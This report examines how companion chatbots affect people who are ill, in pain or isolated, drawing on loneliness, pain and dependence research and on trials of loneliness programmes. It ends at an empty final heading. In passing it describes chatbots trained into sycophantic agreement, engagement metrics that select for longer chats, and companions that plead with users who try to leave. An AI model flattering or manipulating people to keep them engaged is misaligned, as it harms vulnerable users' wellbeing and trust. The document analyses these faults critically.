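# Designing companion AI behaviour for people who are ill, in pain or isolated

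## Illness, pain, isolation and the chatbots people turn to

Companion AI is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for company, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. It may be an app built to offer a virtual friend or a general assistant that the user has come to confide in. People who are ill, in pain or isolated have clear reasons to use one, since it answers at three in the morning, can be reached from bed, and lets them talk about a bad back as often as they like. Chatbots also have habitual ways of responding. One may tend to agree with whatever a person in pain concludes, ask questions, or suggest calling a friend, and over months such a habit could make the person's life easier or more limited. Most trials of companion AI have enrolled healthy adults or students, so conclusions about patients must rely heavily on older research on loneliness and pain.

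### Loneliness, social isolation and living alone

The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) distinguishes loneliness from social isolation. Loneliness is the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, while social isolation is an objective shortage of connections. Living alone describes only a person's household. A widower whose daughters visit every day lives alone but is not isolated. A woman who lives with a large family that thinks she exaggerates her pain may be lonely without being isolated. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 70 studies in which loneliness, isolation and living alone each independently predicted a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death.

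Researchers measure loneliness by asking people about it, most often with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items. A short version has three items, on how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Answers score one point for "hardly or never", two for "some of the time" and three for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9, and researchers commonly treat 6 or more as high loneliness. They measure isolation by counting circumstances such as having no partner at home, rarely being in touch with friends, or belonging to no club.

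### What illness and pain do to a social life

Chronic pain is pain that continues or keeps returning for more than three months, according to the current International Classification of Diseases (*Chronic Pain in the ICD-11*). Pain intensity is how strong the pain feels, and pain interference is how far it hinders daily activities. Of two people with equally strong pain, one may go to work and the other may not leave the house. *Physical exercise and chronic pain in university students* measured intensity and interference separately, as is usual. Participants rated intensity from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the strongest imaginable), then separately rated how much the pain bothered them and how much it affected their daily activities, where 10 meant being unable to do anything. Lucas and Sohi (2024), in *Chronic Pain and High-impact Chronic Pain in U.S. Adults, 2023*, reported that 24.3% of U.S.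 adults had chronic pain. Pain frequently limited life or work for 8.5% of adults, about a third of those with chronic pain.

In the best long-run data, older people who developed pain were lonelier than those who didn't, but the two groups barely differed in social isolation. Bloomberg, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of loneliness, social isolation, and depressive symptoms before and after onset*, followed 7,336 people aged 50 and over in England, half of whom came to report moderate or severe pain. Eight years before the pain began, those people already scored 0.19 points higher than their matched counterparts on the three-item loneliness scale. Eight years after it began, the gap had grown to 0.33 points.

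The way isolation was scored may be part of the explanation. People got a point if they had contact with friends less than once a month, and phone calls and letters counted as contact. Someone who went from seeing friends every week to getting one call a month would therefore score the same as before. Still, illness can reduce people's contact with others. *Chronic disease and social isolation among Canadians* (DiTommaso, Robibaro and Spence, 2026) cites a European study that followed people over time and linked more severe osteoarthritis to a 47% higher risk of becoming isolated.

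But much of the damage seems to happen within existing relationships. *Social influences in the experience of transition to or from long-term (chronic)*, a review of interview research, reports that some people in pain felt shut out by friends once they could no longer join in shared activities. Others cut back their social lives before their pain could burden anyone. *Living with pain* (Christidis, Al-Moraissi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies, including one in which 20 Americans with chronic back pain described a lonely struggle, torn between wanting to manage by themselves and needing help.

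Disbelief makes this worse. *A systematic review with meta-analyses of the association between stigma and chronic* (Hickling, Allani and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which other people, unable to see the pain, took it for an excuse for laziness or drug-taking. It also cites a sample of 300 people with chronic pain whose average stigma score was more than one standard deviation above that of people with other long-term conditions, such as multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease. *The Experience of Stigma in People Affected by Fibromyalgia* describes the same doubt from friends, relatives and clinicians towards people with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but has no visible sign. Some of them said the doubt hurt more than the pain.

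Lost mobility is the most practical of the causes. DiTommaso and colleagues analysed answers from 7,994 Canadians and put diagnosis, pain and disability into one statistical model. Only disability, meaning difficulty with activities such as getting about, self-care and daily tasks, was associated with lower social support. Pain still seems to reduce support, largely by stopping people from doing things. The survey graded pain by how many activities it prevented, which is close to what the disability questions covered, so the model may have attributed some of pain's effect to disability.

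The death of a partner can leave a person living alone, isolated and lonely all at once. *The Role of Virtual Reality in Chronic Pain and Loneliness* lists bereavement among the causes of loneliness in people with pain, along with money trouble from reduced work and the habit of avoiding whatever might hurt. Loneliness can also contribute to pain. *Chronic Pain in Older Adults* reports that lonely older people had 1.61 times the odds of developing chronic pain over seven years compared with those who were not lonely.

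A person in pain may have many relatives they can call and still have nobody who believes them. A chatbot might help with that kind of loneliness, because part of what the person lacks is a patient listener. It cannot drive them to the clinic or add to the people they know.

### Companion apps, general assistants and therapeutic chatbots

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 sources and sorts chatbots by purpose. Companion apps mainly offer a relationship. In Replika, a well-known example, the user customises an avatar and talks to it as a personal chatbot. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are assistants for writing, searching and coding that many people also use for company. Therapeutic chatbots deliver a defined psychological method for a specific condition. Woebot, for example, drew on cognitive behavioural therapy,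 which teaches people to notice and test distorted thoughts, and researchers tested it on symptoms of depression. A therapeutic purpose can also bring a product under medical device rules.

Replika and ChatGPT both count as companion AI when someone relies on them for company, whatever their makers intended. Grohol argues that moving from a purpose-built therapeutic tool to a general chatbot changes the kind of risk, because the general chatbot has no defined scope, safety protocol or clinical oversight. This is too sweeping about safety, since the training of general chatbots normally includes a safety stage, as Li and colleagues describe. But Grohol is right about scope, because the designers of general assistants did not decide in advance how they should handle repeated conversations about the same sore hip.

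### Where a chatbot's disposition comes from

A disposition is a stable tendency in how an AI system responds, such as agreeing readily or suggesting contact with other people. It is easiest to see by comparing responses to the same message. Suppose a woman with chronic back pain writes that she has had another terrible night, has just cancelled Sunday lunch with her sister for the third time, and thinks her sister has stopped believing her.

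A chatbot that tends to agree might reply, "You were right to cancel. Rest, and don't waste energy on someone who doubts you." This is warm, but it endorses a guess about the sister for which there is no evidence. A chatbot that tends to listen might write, "No sleep, and then having to make that call again. What did she say?" Clinicians call this validation, which means acknowledging an experience as real and understandable without agreeing with every conclusion the person draws from it. A chatbot that tends to point people towards others could answer, "That sounds like a miserable night. Would she come to you for an hour instead?" Any of the three might seem kind on a single evening. But the woman may send a similar message every week for a year, and the chatbot will then have nudged her in the same direction about fifty times.

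Several layers of design produce these tendencies. The first is a language model that has learned to continue text in almost any voice. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard form, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. That model's scores serve as the reward signal in further training, so the chatbot comes to do more of what the raters liked. Li and colleagues note that this kind of training can strengthen supportive language and deference, which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use but can also make it too agreeable when a situation is unclear. This fault is usually called sycophancy.

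The company selling the product also shapes how the chatbot behaves. A system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the chatbot receives before the conversation starts. It might instruct the chatbot to act as a devoted friend or to keep its answers short. Persona settings let users choose a name, a character or a type of relationship. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, so the chatbot can ask on Tuesday about Monday's scan. It can also carry forward a mistaken idea, such as that the sister doesn't believe the user.

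The metric a company uses to judge its chatbot also affects how the chatbot behaves. The clearest documented case is Microsoft's XiaoIce, a Chinese-language companion chatbot that by its makers' account has reached more than 660 million users. Li and colleagues report that its designers aimed for long-term engagement and measured it in conversation turns per session. A team that repeatedly tests two versions and keeps the one with longer chats will end up selecting for whatever keeps people talking, even if nobody intends to. Grohol goes further, arguing that engagement targets push chatbots to agree and affirm where a therapist would gently challenge. This is plausible, but the research Grohol cites shows only that language models tend to side with their users, not that engagement targets are the cause.

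How a chatbot behaves also changes over time, because providers keep updating models, prompts and memory features. A trial's results describe the version its participants used, and an app with the same name may behave differently a year later.

### How many people are lonely, and how many turn to chatbots

WHO's Commission on Social Connection estimated in 2025 that one in six people worldwide is lonely, and linked loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. Rates were highest among teenagers, and between 17% and 21% of people aged 13 to 29 reported feeling lonely. About 24% of people in low-income countries were lonely, twice the rate in high-income countries. Social isolation, for which WHO has less data, may affect up to one in three older adults.

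Estimates of how many people use chatbots for support depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used one for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Three months later, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but for a much wider category that, as Newsday reported, included entertainment and relationship advice as well as seeking connection when alone. Of that 27%, 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and 11% would rather talk to it than to friends or family. Emotional dependence goes further than such a preference and involves distress when the chatbot is unavailable or trouble limiting its use.

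Severely distressed AI users are more likely than AI users overall to turn to it for mental health support. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint, found that 29.3% of 584 adult users had sought emotional support or coping advice from AI, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. People who tend to avoid closeness with others were less likely to do so, even when they were distressed. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported matching figures in November from research on generative AI users by the psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval. All these percentages exclude distressed people who do not already use AI.

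Chronic pain becomes more common with age, but it is mostly young people who turn to chatbots for support. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 said they get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 1%. Elderly patients with conditions such as arthritis were therefore a minority of the people who used chatbots for comfort in 2026, and of those whom researchers could easily recruit.

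### How to read the evidence

The November finding comes from a cross-sectional survey, in which people answer questions at a single point in time. Such a survey can show that distress and chatbot use go together, but not whether distress leads people to chatbots, chatbots add to the distress, or something else, such as a painful illness, leads to both. Following the same people for years, as Bloomberg and colleagues did, at least shows what came first. Surveys also miss people. Only 25% of those approached for the Canadian survey took part, and it excluded anyone living in an institution, including some of the sickest people in the country.

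A randomised trial can test whether a chatbot causes a change by letting chance decide who gets it. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot. The meaning of that difference depends on what the other group received. Grohol describes a trial in which young adults who used Woebot had fewer depressive symptoms after two weeks than a group who received only information. The result favours Woebot over reading material, but doesn't show how it compares with a therapist, a weekly phone call from a volunteer, or a general chatbot. Doing better than a waiting list is even easier, because people on it know they are getting nothing.

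An effect size expresses how large a difference is in units that can be compared between studies. A common one, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. By the convention that Hickling and colleagues follow, 0.20 to 0.49 is small, 0.50 to 0.79 moderate, and 0.80 or more large. In the English pain data, people who would later report pain averaged 4.3 on the loneliness scale at the start of the study, against 4.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Dividing the difference of 0.3 by 1.5 gives 0.2, which only just counts as small. Yet 22.2% of the first group were highly lonely, against 15.0% of the second. A small rise in average loneliness can therefore mean many more highly lonely people, and a chatbot that lowered the average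 by the same amount could substantially reduce their number.

A trial is little help if it studied the wrong product or the wrong people. Li and colleagues found the strongest evidence for therapeutic chatbots, which reduced symptoms over short periods in some settings. They judged the evidence that companion chatbots lastingly reduce loneliness to be still emerging. They graded their sources partly to stop readers from crediting companion apps with results from therapeutic chatbots. Readers should be just as careful about differences between patients, because two weeks of good results among young adults with low mood are weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect a housebound person in pain over a year.

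## When reliance on a chatbot becomes harmful dependence

People who talk to a chatbot every day may do so because they enjoy it, because it helps with something they can't manage alone, or because they can't stop. Researchers have used "dependence" for all three. Designers need to tell them apart, because an app that treats enjoyment as addiction will withhold comfort from people who have little of it.

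### Five things that look alike

How often someone uses a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 687 Chinese students and found a correlation of 0.36 between how often the students used chatbots and their dependence scores. The two measures therefore shared about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared).

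Attachment has a narrower meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond. Someone with such a bond wants to stay close to the other person, turns to them in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Most adults have a bond like this with a partner, parent or close friend, and it usually does them good.

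Practical reliance means using a tool for something that is hard to do without it. A man with a hearing aid may wear it fourteen hours a day, become upset when it dies and be unable to follow a dinner conversation until he replaces the battery, but the hearing aid lets him do more than he could without it. A woman with weak hands who dictates her letters to a chatbot relies on it in the same way. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes such reliance from over-reliance, in which people accept a system's answers without checking them.

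A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for calm or comfort so much that they feel distressed without it or struggle to limit their use. Dependence comes in degrees, and a mild form may do very little harm.

Behavioural addiction is the most serious of the five. It extends the idea of drug addiction to activities such as gambling and gaming. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three of its usual components: salience (the activity dominates thought and behaviour), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels bad). Dolan counts use as problematic only when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite conflict and real harm.

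### The marks of harm

Yan reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or damage to a person's life. For people who are already ill, requiring both is safer. Reliance becomes harmful dependence when a person cannot control their chatbot use or is distressed without it, and the use also reduces their human contact, activity, medical care or ability to get through the day. A chatbot can harm someone who is not dependent on it, for instance by persuading an occasional user to give up exercise, but that harm needs a different remedy.

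Someone who knows the person can check for each mark, provided they also consider what the illness might be doing.

| Mark | What would count as evidence | What illness can produce by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Repeated failed attempts to cut down, or chatting on long after deciding to stop | Long sessions on nights when pain prevents sleep |
| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Distress that outlasts the outage or stops the person from coping | Low mood from a flare-up on the same day |
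| Displacement | Turning down a visit, skipping exercises or delaying an appointment in order to chat | Fewer outings because travel hurts |
| Worse functioning | Poorer sleep, self-care or daily activity after chatbot use increased | The same decline because the disease has progressed |

Distress on its own is the weakest sign of harmful dependence, because people are also upset when they lose things that were good for them. After Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play, users reported grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. But *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a Norwegian interview study in which people grieved after Replika changed, then ended their relationship with it. Someone in withdrawal usually seeks more of what they have lost, so leaving looks more like mourning, or like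 ending a friendship with someone who has changed.

### Does heavy use by a vulnerable person show harm?

Many people would worry about a sick, lonely person who spends hours a day with a chatbot. To get from that worry to the conclusion that the chatbot is harming them, all of the following must be true:

1. The person uses the chatbot heavily.
2. The person is vulnerable, for instance because of illness or isolation.
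3. The heavy use means that they have lost control of it or can't cope without it.
4. The hours come out of human contact, activity or care.
5. That loss leaves them worse off.

A woman who cannot leave her bed and has no other company might talk to a chatbot for four hours a day. She is vulnerable and relies heavily on the chatbot. Her vulnerability is a reason to expect that any harm would affect her severely, but it doesn't show that harm has happened.

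The number of hours does not establish the third premise. Four hours is a quarter of a sixteen-hour waking day, and she has nobody else to spend it with. Her illness explains the amount without compulsion. Better evidence would be whether she can put the phone down when a nurse arrives or when she wants to sleep.

Although the fourth premise looks weakest because she has no company for the chatbot to displace, it could still be cutting into her sleep or the exercises a physiotherapist set her. Without it, she might only watch television or lie awake, but over a year she might also have made friends. If she turned down a volunteer visitor in March because the chatbot was enough, her lack of company in December is partly a result of using it, which a single snapshot of her life wouldn't show.

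A bedbound person would score poorly on almost any questionnaire about functioning, so testing the fifth premise means comparing her with her own past. If she sleeps, eats and manages her pain at least as well as she did before, the argument fails for her.

A more careful version of the argument is only that heavy use makes harm more likely, and there is some evidence for this. *When the market asks no price* cites research by Fang and colleagues that linked greater daily use of ChatGPT to more loneliness. But in the student survey, frequency of use correlated at only 0.21 with the part of the questionnaire that covers conflicts and difficulties in daily life, so the two shared about 4% of their variation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) identifies a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month panel study as the strongest studies suggesting that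 chatbots replace human contact. Neither compared chatbot users with people doing something that didn't involve AI.

Heavy use is therefore a good reason to ask the woman some questions, but not to cut her off. Because the chatbot is her only source of company, though, an outage that would merely annoy another user could leave her entirely alone.

### Older chatbot users in Guangzhou

Few studies have examined both companionship and dependence among older people. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) did so in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Between March and May 2026, they surveyed people aged 60 and over through six community health centres in Guangzhou and the neighbourhoods the centres served. Of the 427 people in the analysis, 168 had used a chatbot in the previous three months for company, to share feelings or everyday experiences,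 or for reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general Chinese chatbot. The other 259 formed the comparison group, which included people who used AI only for tasks such as looking things up.

Users had fewer human ties than non-users but were less lonely. They scored 14.4 against 16.6 on the six-item Lubben scale, which runs from 0 to 30 and asks how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can ask for help. On the three-item UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, they scored 5.01 against 5.87.

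Chen and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much loneliness differs between users and non-users who are alike on the other measured characteristics, such as age, income, health and recent bereavement. Their model also let the difference vary with the number of human ties:

gap in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (ties score − 15.7) ÷ 5

The gap between users and similar non-users was largest among people with the fewest human ties. At the average ties score of 15.7, the last part of the formula is zero and the gap is −1.175, meaning that users scored almost 1.2 points lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.46 to −0.89. At a ties score of 12, the last part is 0.587 × (−3.7 ÷ 5), or about −0.43, which widens the gap to −1.61. At a score of 20, the gap shrinks to −0.67.

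That could mean a chatbot helps most when nobody else is there to listen. It could also reflect the loneliness scale, whose minimum of 3 leaves well-connected people less room to score lower. That limit probably isn't the whole explanation, since non-users with a ties score of 20 still had a predicted average of 5.3.

The size of the gap is a reason for caution, because it exceeds the 0.86 extra points of loneliness associated with a bereavement in the past year in the same model. Yet 36% of the users turned to a chatbot for company less than once a week, and those who did so more often were not clearly less lonely. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between people who take up chatbots and those who don't.

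Chen and colleagues measured emotional dependence among the 168 users with four statements, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, finding it hard to stop using it, and struggling to manage emotions without it. The average score was 2.69. Each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness (confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), after adjustment for human ties, frequency of use and the other characteristics.

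These two results can't be combined to calculate the level of dependence at which users become as lonely as non-users. Each extra point of dependence is associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness, but only among users, because non-users have no dependence score. The average user is 1.175 points less lonely than a non-user, but that average already includes users at every level of dependence, and it comes from a model that doesn't adjust for frequency of use. To learn whether the most dependent users are lonelier than similar non-users, researchers would have to compare those two groups directly.

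Both results can be true. People with walking sticks might fall less often than equally frail people without them, while the stick users who lean hardest fall most because their legs are weak. Similarly, loneliness could make people depend on a chatbot. Dependence could also deepen loneliness, or earlier distress could cause both. A cross-sectional survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

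The three-month window could also make chatbots look better than they are, because anyone who had tried one, found it no help and given up before then counted as a non-user. The researchers did not draw their sample at random from the city's older population, so the 39% who used chatbots for company is not an estimate of how common this is in Guangzhou. Users were also better educated and more confident with apps than non-users, and statistical adjustment can only account for differences the researchers measured.

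Most participants were neither housebound nor isolated. Only 17% had any limitation in everyday personal activities, and 16% lived alone. Staff recruited them in person at health centres and community events, so a bedbound person would rarely have had the chance to take part. The survey offers some reassurance about older people with few social ties who use chatbots in moderation, but it can't show how four hours of chatbot use a day affects someone who never goes out.

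### Is it attachment or addiction?

A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed 12 original studies of chatbots and social robots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. As Dolan reported on 2 December 2026, the team concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not establish either attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. Involvement varied widely, and there was no single path from warm feelings to disorder. In one of the reviewed studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the app. These figures show that the students valued the app, but not whether it met all four functions of attachment or whether they had lost control of their use.

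The review concludes only that evidence is lacking, and its 12 studies cannot rule out addiction in some users. The team did not aim to find every study and had lost the records of its original database search. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and the review covered work only up to 2025.

De Freitas argues the opposite on attachment, claiming that users of companion apps show all four markers unusually strongly. For example, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence is thinnest for the companion as a base from which to explore the world. That evidence includes a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot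 came to feel more connected to their university. The evidence for the four markers also comes largely from different groups using different products, so it doesn't show that a typical user's bond has all four.

De Freitas regards attachment to a chatbot as potentially beneficial and objects to features that exploit it, such as companions that plead with users who try to leave. So even if De Freitas is right, attachment would not amount to harm.

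The case for addiction is weaker. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could worsen psychiatric illness in vulnerable people. They draw on emerging clinical observations, which can alert doctors to a rare danger but can't establish a new disorder. *When the market asks no price* also cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Addiction researchers look for this pattern because people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. But the percentage alone is weak evidence, since about a quarter of people would show the same pattern if both ratings rose or fell at random.

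### How dependence scales are built, and what they miss in ill people

Most dependence scales began as scales for something else. Chen, Wang and colleagues based theirs on questionnaires about smartphones, social media, short videos, gaming and the internet, and on interviews with 31 students chosen because they rated themselves as highly dependent on chatbots. This produced 51 statements, which 547 students rated. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method that groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and dropped those that fitted no group or more than one. Twenty statements remained, in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact.

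Other studies adapted existing questionnaires to measure dependence on AI. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* used eight items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, including one on failed attempts to cut down. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* used a questionnaire about craving a romantic partner, with AI substituted for the partner.

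Borrowed questionnaire items carry over assumptions about what a healthy life looks like. Asking about mood makes sense for a student who feels better after hours of gaming, because the student may be avoiding an essay. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, described in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, also treats a better mood after using a chatbot as a sign of dependence. But for someone in pain, feeling better may be the whole purpose of the conversation, and relief is no more a sign of dependence here than it is with a heating pad. The scale also covers difficulty functioning without chatbots, so a woman who can't type and uses one to write to her doctor would score higher because of an ordinary practical need.

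The same scales can also miss harm. Questions about conflict with friends, work or study reveal little about a person who has already lost all three to illness. Scales built for students were not designed to cover skipped exercises, delayed appointments or broken sleep, which are harms a bedbound person can still suffer. The four Guangzhou statements omit displacement and functioning, so a high score on them indicates emotional dependence but not whether it is harmful.

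The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off to separate normal scores from worrying ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A measure that puts three-quarters of users in those categories probably captures ordinary reliance along with any more serious dependence.

Yan compared ten of these instruments and found that some measured loss of control, some emotional closeness and some delegation of tasks, often under similar names. Researchers had developed several with students or in a single country, and Yan calls for direct study of older and clinically vulnerable users. Without such studies, a score on one of these scales is weak evidence about a patient. It would be more useful to ask what the person did the last time the app was down, whether they have turned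 down a visit or put off seeing a doctor to keep chatting, and how their sleep and daily activities compare with three months ago.

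## What reduces loneliness: evidence from programmes between people

A chatbot that causes no dependence may still do nothing for a person's loneliness. One fair way to judge it is to compare it with programmes in which people help one another. Researchers have tested visits, phone calls, activity groups and therapy for loneliness in well over a hundred randomised trials. Designers can use the results to estimate how much relief is realistic and which kinds of conversation tend to bring it.

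### How loneliness sustains itself

Most loneliness is brief. In *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011) compare it to hunger. Both are unpleasant signals that normally fade once the person acts on them, and a lonely person might do so by going home to their family.

Some people stay lonely for years, though. In *Loneliness matters* (2010), the psychologists Louise Hawkley and John Cacioppo argue that this happens because feeling cut off from others feels like being in danger, so a lonely person becomes alert to signs of rejection without meaning to. In their account, as quoted in *Loneliness correlates and associations with health variables in the general population*, lonely people also remember more bad encounters than others do and expect the next one to go badly. They keep their distance and other people do the same, which confirms what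 they expected. For example, a man who thinks his old workmates find him dull might leave a reunion early. If they then don't invite him to the next one, he takes it as proof that they find him dull.

Masi and colleagues describe two studies that support parts of this cycle. In one, researchers used hypnosis to make people feel lonelier, and the same people then felt shyer, more anxious and less socially skilled. In the other, 134 students recorded their mood and the quality of their interactions at nine random moments a day for a week. Bad interactions predicted worse mood later, and worse mood predicted worse interactions.

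Whether lonely people are more alert to threat is less certain. *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* reports four studies that found no link between loneliness and how much negative social information distracted people. Lonely people could still misinterpret what they notice, for example by taking a friend's neutral remark as an attack, even if they don't notice threats any faster than others.

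The cycle may explain only part of the loneliness of people who are ill. A woman who believes her relatives think she exaggerates her pain may be right. A man who can't manage the stairs may stay at home without fearing anybody, and a lift would help him more than a change in outlook.

### Four kinds of programme

Masi and colleagues sorted programmes by what they try to change. Some create more opportunities for contact, through outings, activity groups or online chat rooms, on the assumption that company itself reduces loneliness. Others teach social skills such as starting a conversation or coping with a silence, often through role-play. These suit people who struggle to make friends because they lack these skills, but many lonely people already have them.

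Social support programmes offer regular care or companionship, such as a weekly visit or phone call from a volunteer befriender, in the hope that the lonely person will come to feel connected to someone. Psychological programmes aim to change the person's expectations of others. In cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, people treat a thought such as "they only invited me out of pity" as a hypothesis to test. *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness* lists typical targets, including the beliefs that one deserves to be lonely and that any attempt at friendship will end in rejection.

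A companion chatbot that mainly offers warm, regular conversation most resembles a befriender, but it could also ask the questions a therapist would. The difference between befriending and therapy programmes therefore matters a great deal for its design.

### Which kinds work best

Masi and colleagues pooled 20 randomised trials and found a small average effect of −0.20, where a negative number means less loneliness than in the comparison group. Programmes that addressed participants' expectations reduced loneliness much more than the rest, but that result came from four trials with 352 people in total.

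There is now far more evidence. A team led by Mathias Lasgaard pooled 280 studies in *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness* (2025), including 122 randomised trials that reported results at the end of the programme. Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues analysed the randomised trials in more detail in *Hvilke interventioner kan mindske ensomhed* ("Which interventions can reduce loneliness", 2026). Across 13,971 participants, the average effect on loneliness was −0.50.

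*The effectiveness of remote delivered intervention for loneliness reduction in older adults* grouped remote programmes into the same four types. Brackets show the number of trials, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone could explain.

| Type of programme | Masi and colleagues | Lasgaard and colleagues | Remote programmes for older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | −0.60 (4) | −0.59 (48) | −1.04 (3) |
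| Social support | −0.16 (12) | −0.32 (36) | −0.47 (3) |
| More contact | −0.06 (2)* | −0.46 (22) | −0.13 (6)* |
| Social skills | 0.02 (2)* | −0.42 (24) | −0.48 (1)* |

Psychological programmes rank first in every column. Other recent reviews agree. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* found the largest effect (0.73 in favour of treatment) for cognitive behavioural therapy, and *What works to reduce loneliness* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) ranked psychological programmes highest. These reviews probably share many trials, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

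The lead of psychological programmes is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Lasgaard and colleagues counted mindfulness courses and some counselling as psychological, as well as therapy that tests beliefs. When they compared each type of programme with all the others, the only statistically reliable difference was that social support did worse. They suggest this is because close relationships take longer to form than a couple of months of weekly visits.

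Group programmes reduced loneliness more than one-to-one programmes, with average effects of −0.59 and −0.31 respectively. Programmes led by volunteers and other non-professionals (−0.59) did about as well as those led by professionals (−0.66). Programmes that people worked through alone, for instance with a smartphone app, had an effect of only −0.11. Digital programmes did worse than others (−0.30 against −0.60), but that difference was no longer reliable when extreme results were left out.

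These figures are a reason for caution about chatbots, which are digital, work one-to-one and involve no human helper. The figures aren't conclusive, because nobody assigned programmes to these categories at random and one self-help app can count in all three. A chatbot can also respond to the user, which written exercises can't. The search for trials ended in March 2024, too early to include many studies of current chatbots.

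If scores on the three-item loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, as they did in the English pain study, a typical social support programme would lower loneliness by about half a point, a psychological one by about 0.9 points, and the self-administered programmes by less than 0.2. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap, almost 1.2 points, between chatbot users and similar non-users in Guangzhou. It would be surprising if casual chatbot use outperformed therapy, which is another reason to doubt that the chatbots caused the whole gap.

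### How far to trust the averages

Lasgaard and colleagues rated their overall confidence in these estimates as low, so the true effect could well differ. Two-thirds of the 146 trials they reviewed had fewer than 100 participants, and they judged only 17% to be of high quality. In 56% of the trials, it was unclear how the researchers had randomised people. Participants also usually know whether they are getting help, which can bias their answers to questionnaires about feelings.

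The results also varied widely between trials. About 87% of this variation reflected real differences in people, programmes or methods rather than chance, so the average predicts little about any one programme. *The Role of Psychological Interventions in the Mental Health* pooled seven studies of older adults and got −0.11 from a model that assumes a single true effect, but −1.08 from one that lets the effect differ between studies. The second model gives small studies more weight, and one of the seven reported an implausibly large effect of −3.94.

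Reviews disagree about whether the benefit lasts. Lasgaard and colleagues found an effect of −0.41 across 33 trials one to six months after the programmes ended, only a little smaller than the effect at the end. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* found no significant effect at follow-up, but it pooled only 16 trials and could easily have missed a modest effect. The benefit seems more likely than not to last a few months. Few trials followed people for a year or more, so there is little evidence about longer-term effects.

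Studies without a comparison group can overstate how much a programme helps. Masi and colleagues found an average change in loneliness of −0.37 in studies that only measured people before and after a programme, almost twice the effect in randomised trials. People often join when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better anyway, partly because loneliness prompts them to seek company. The same is probably true of people who download a companion app on a bad night.

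### People who are housebound, ill or old

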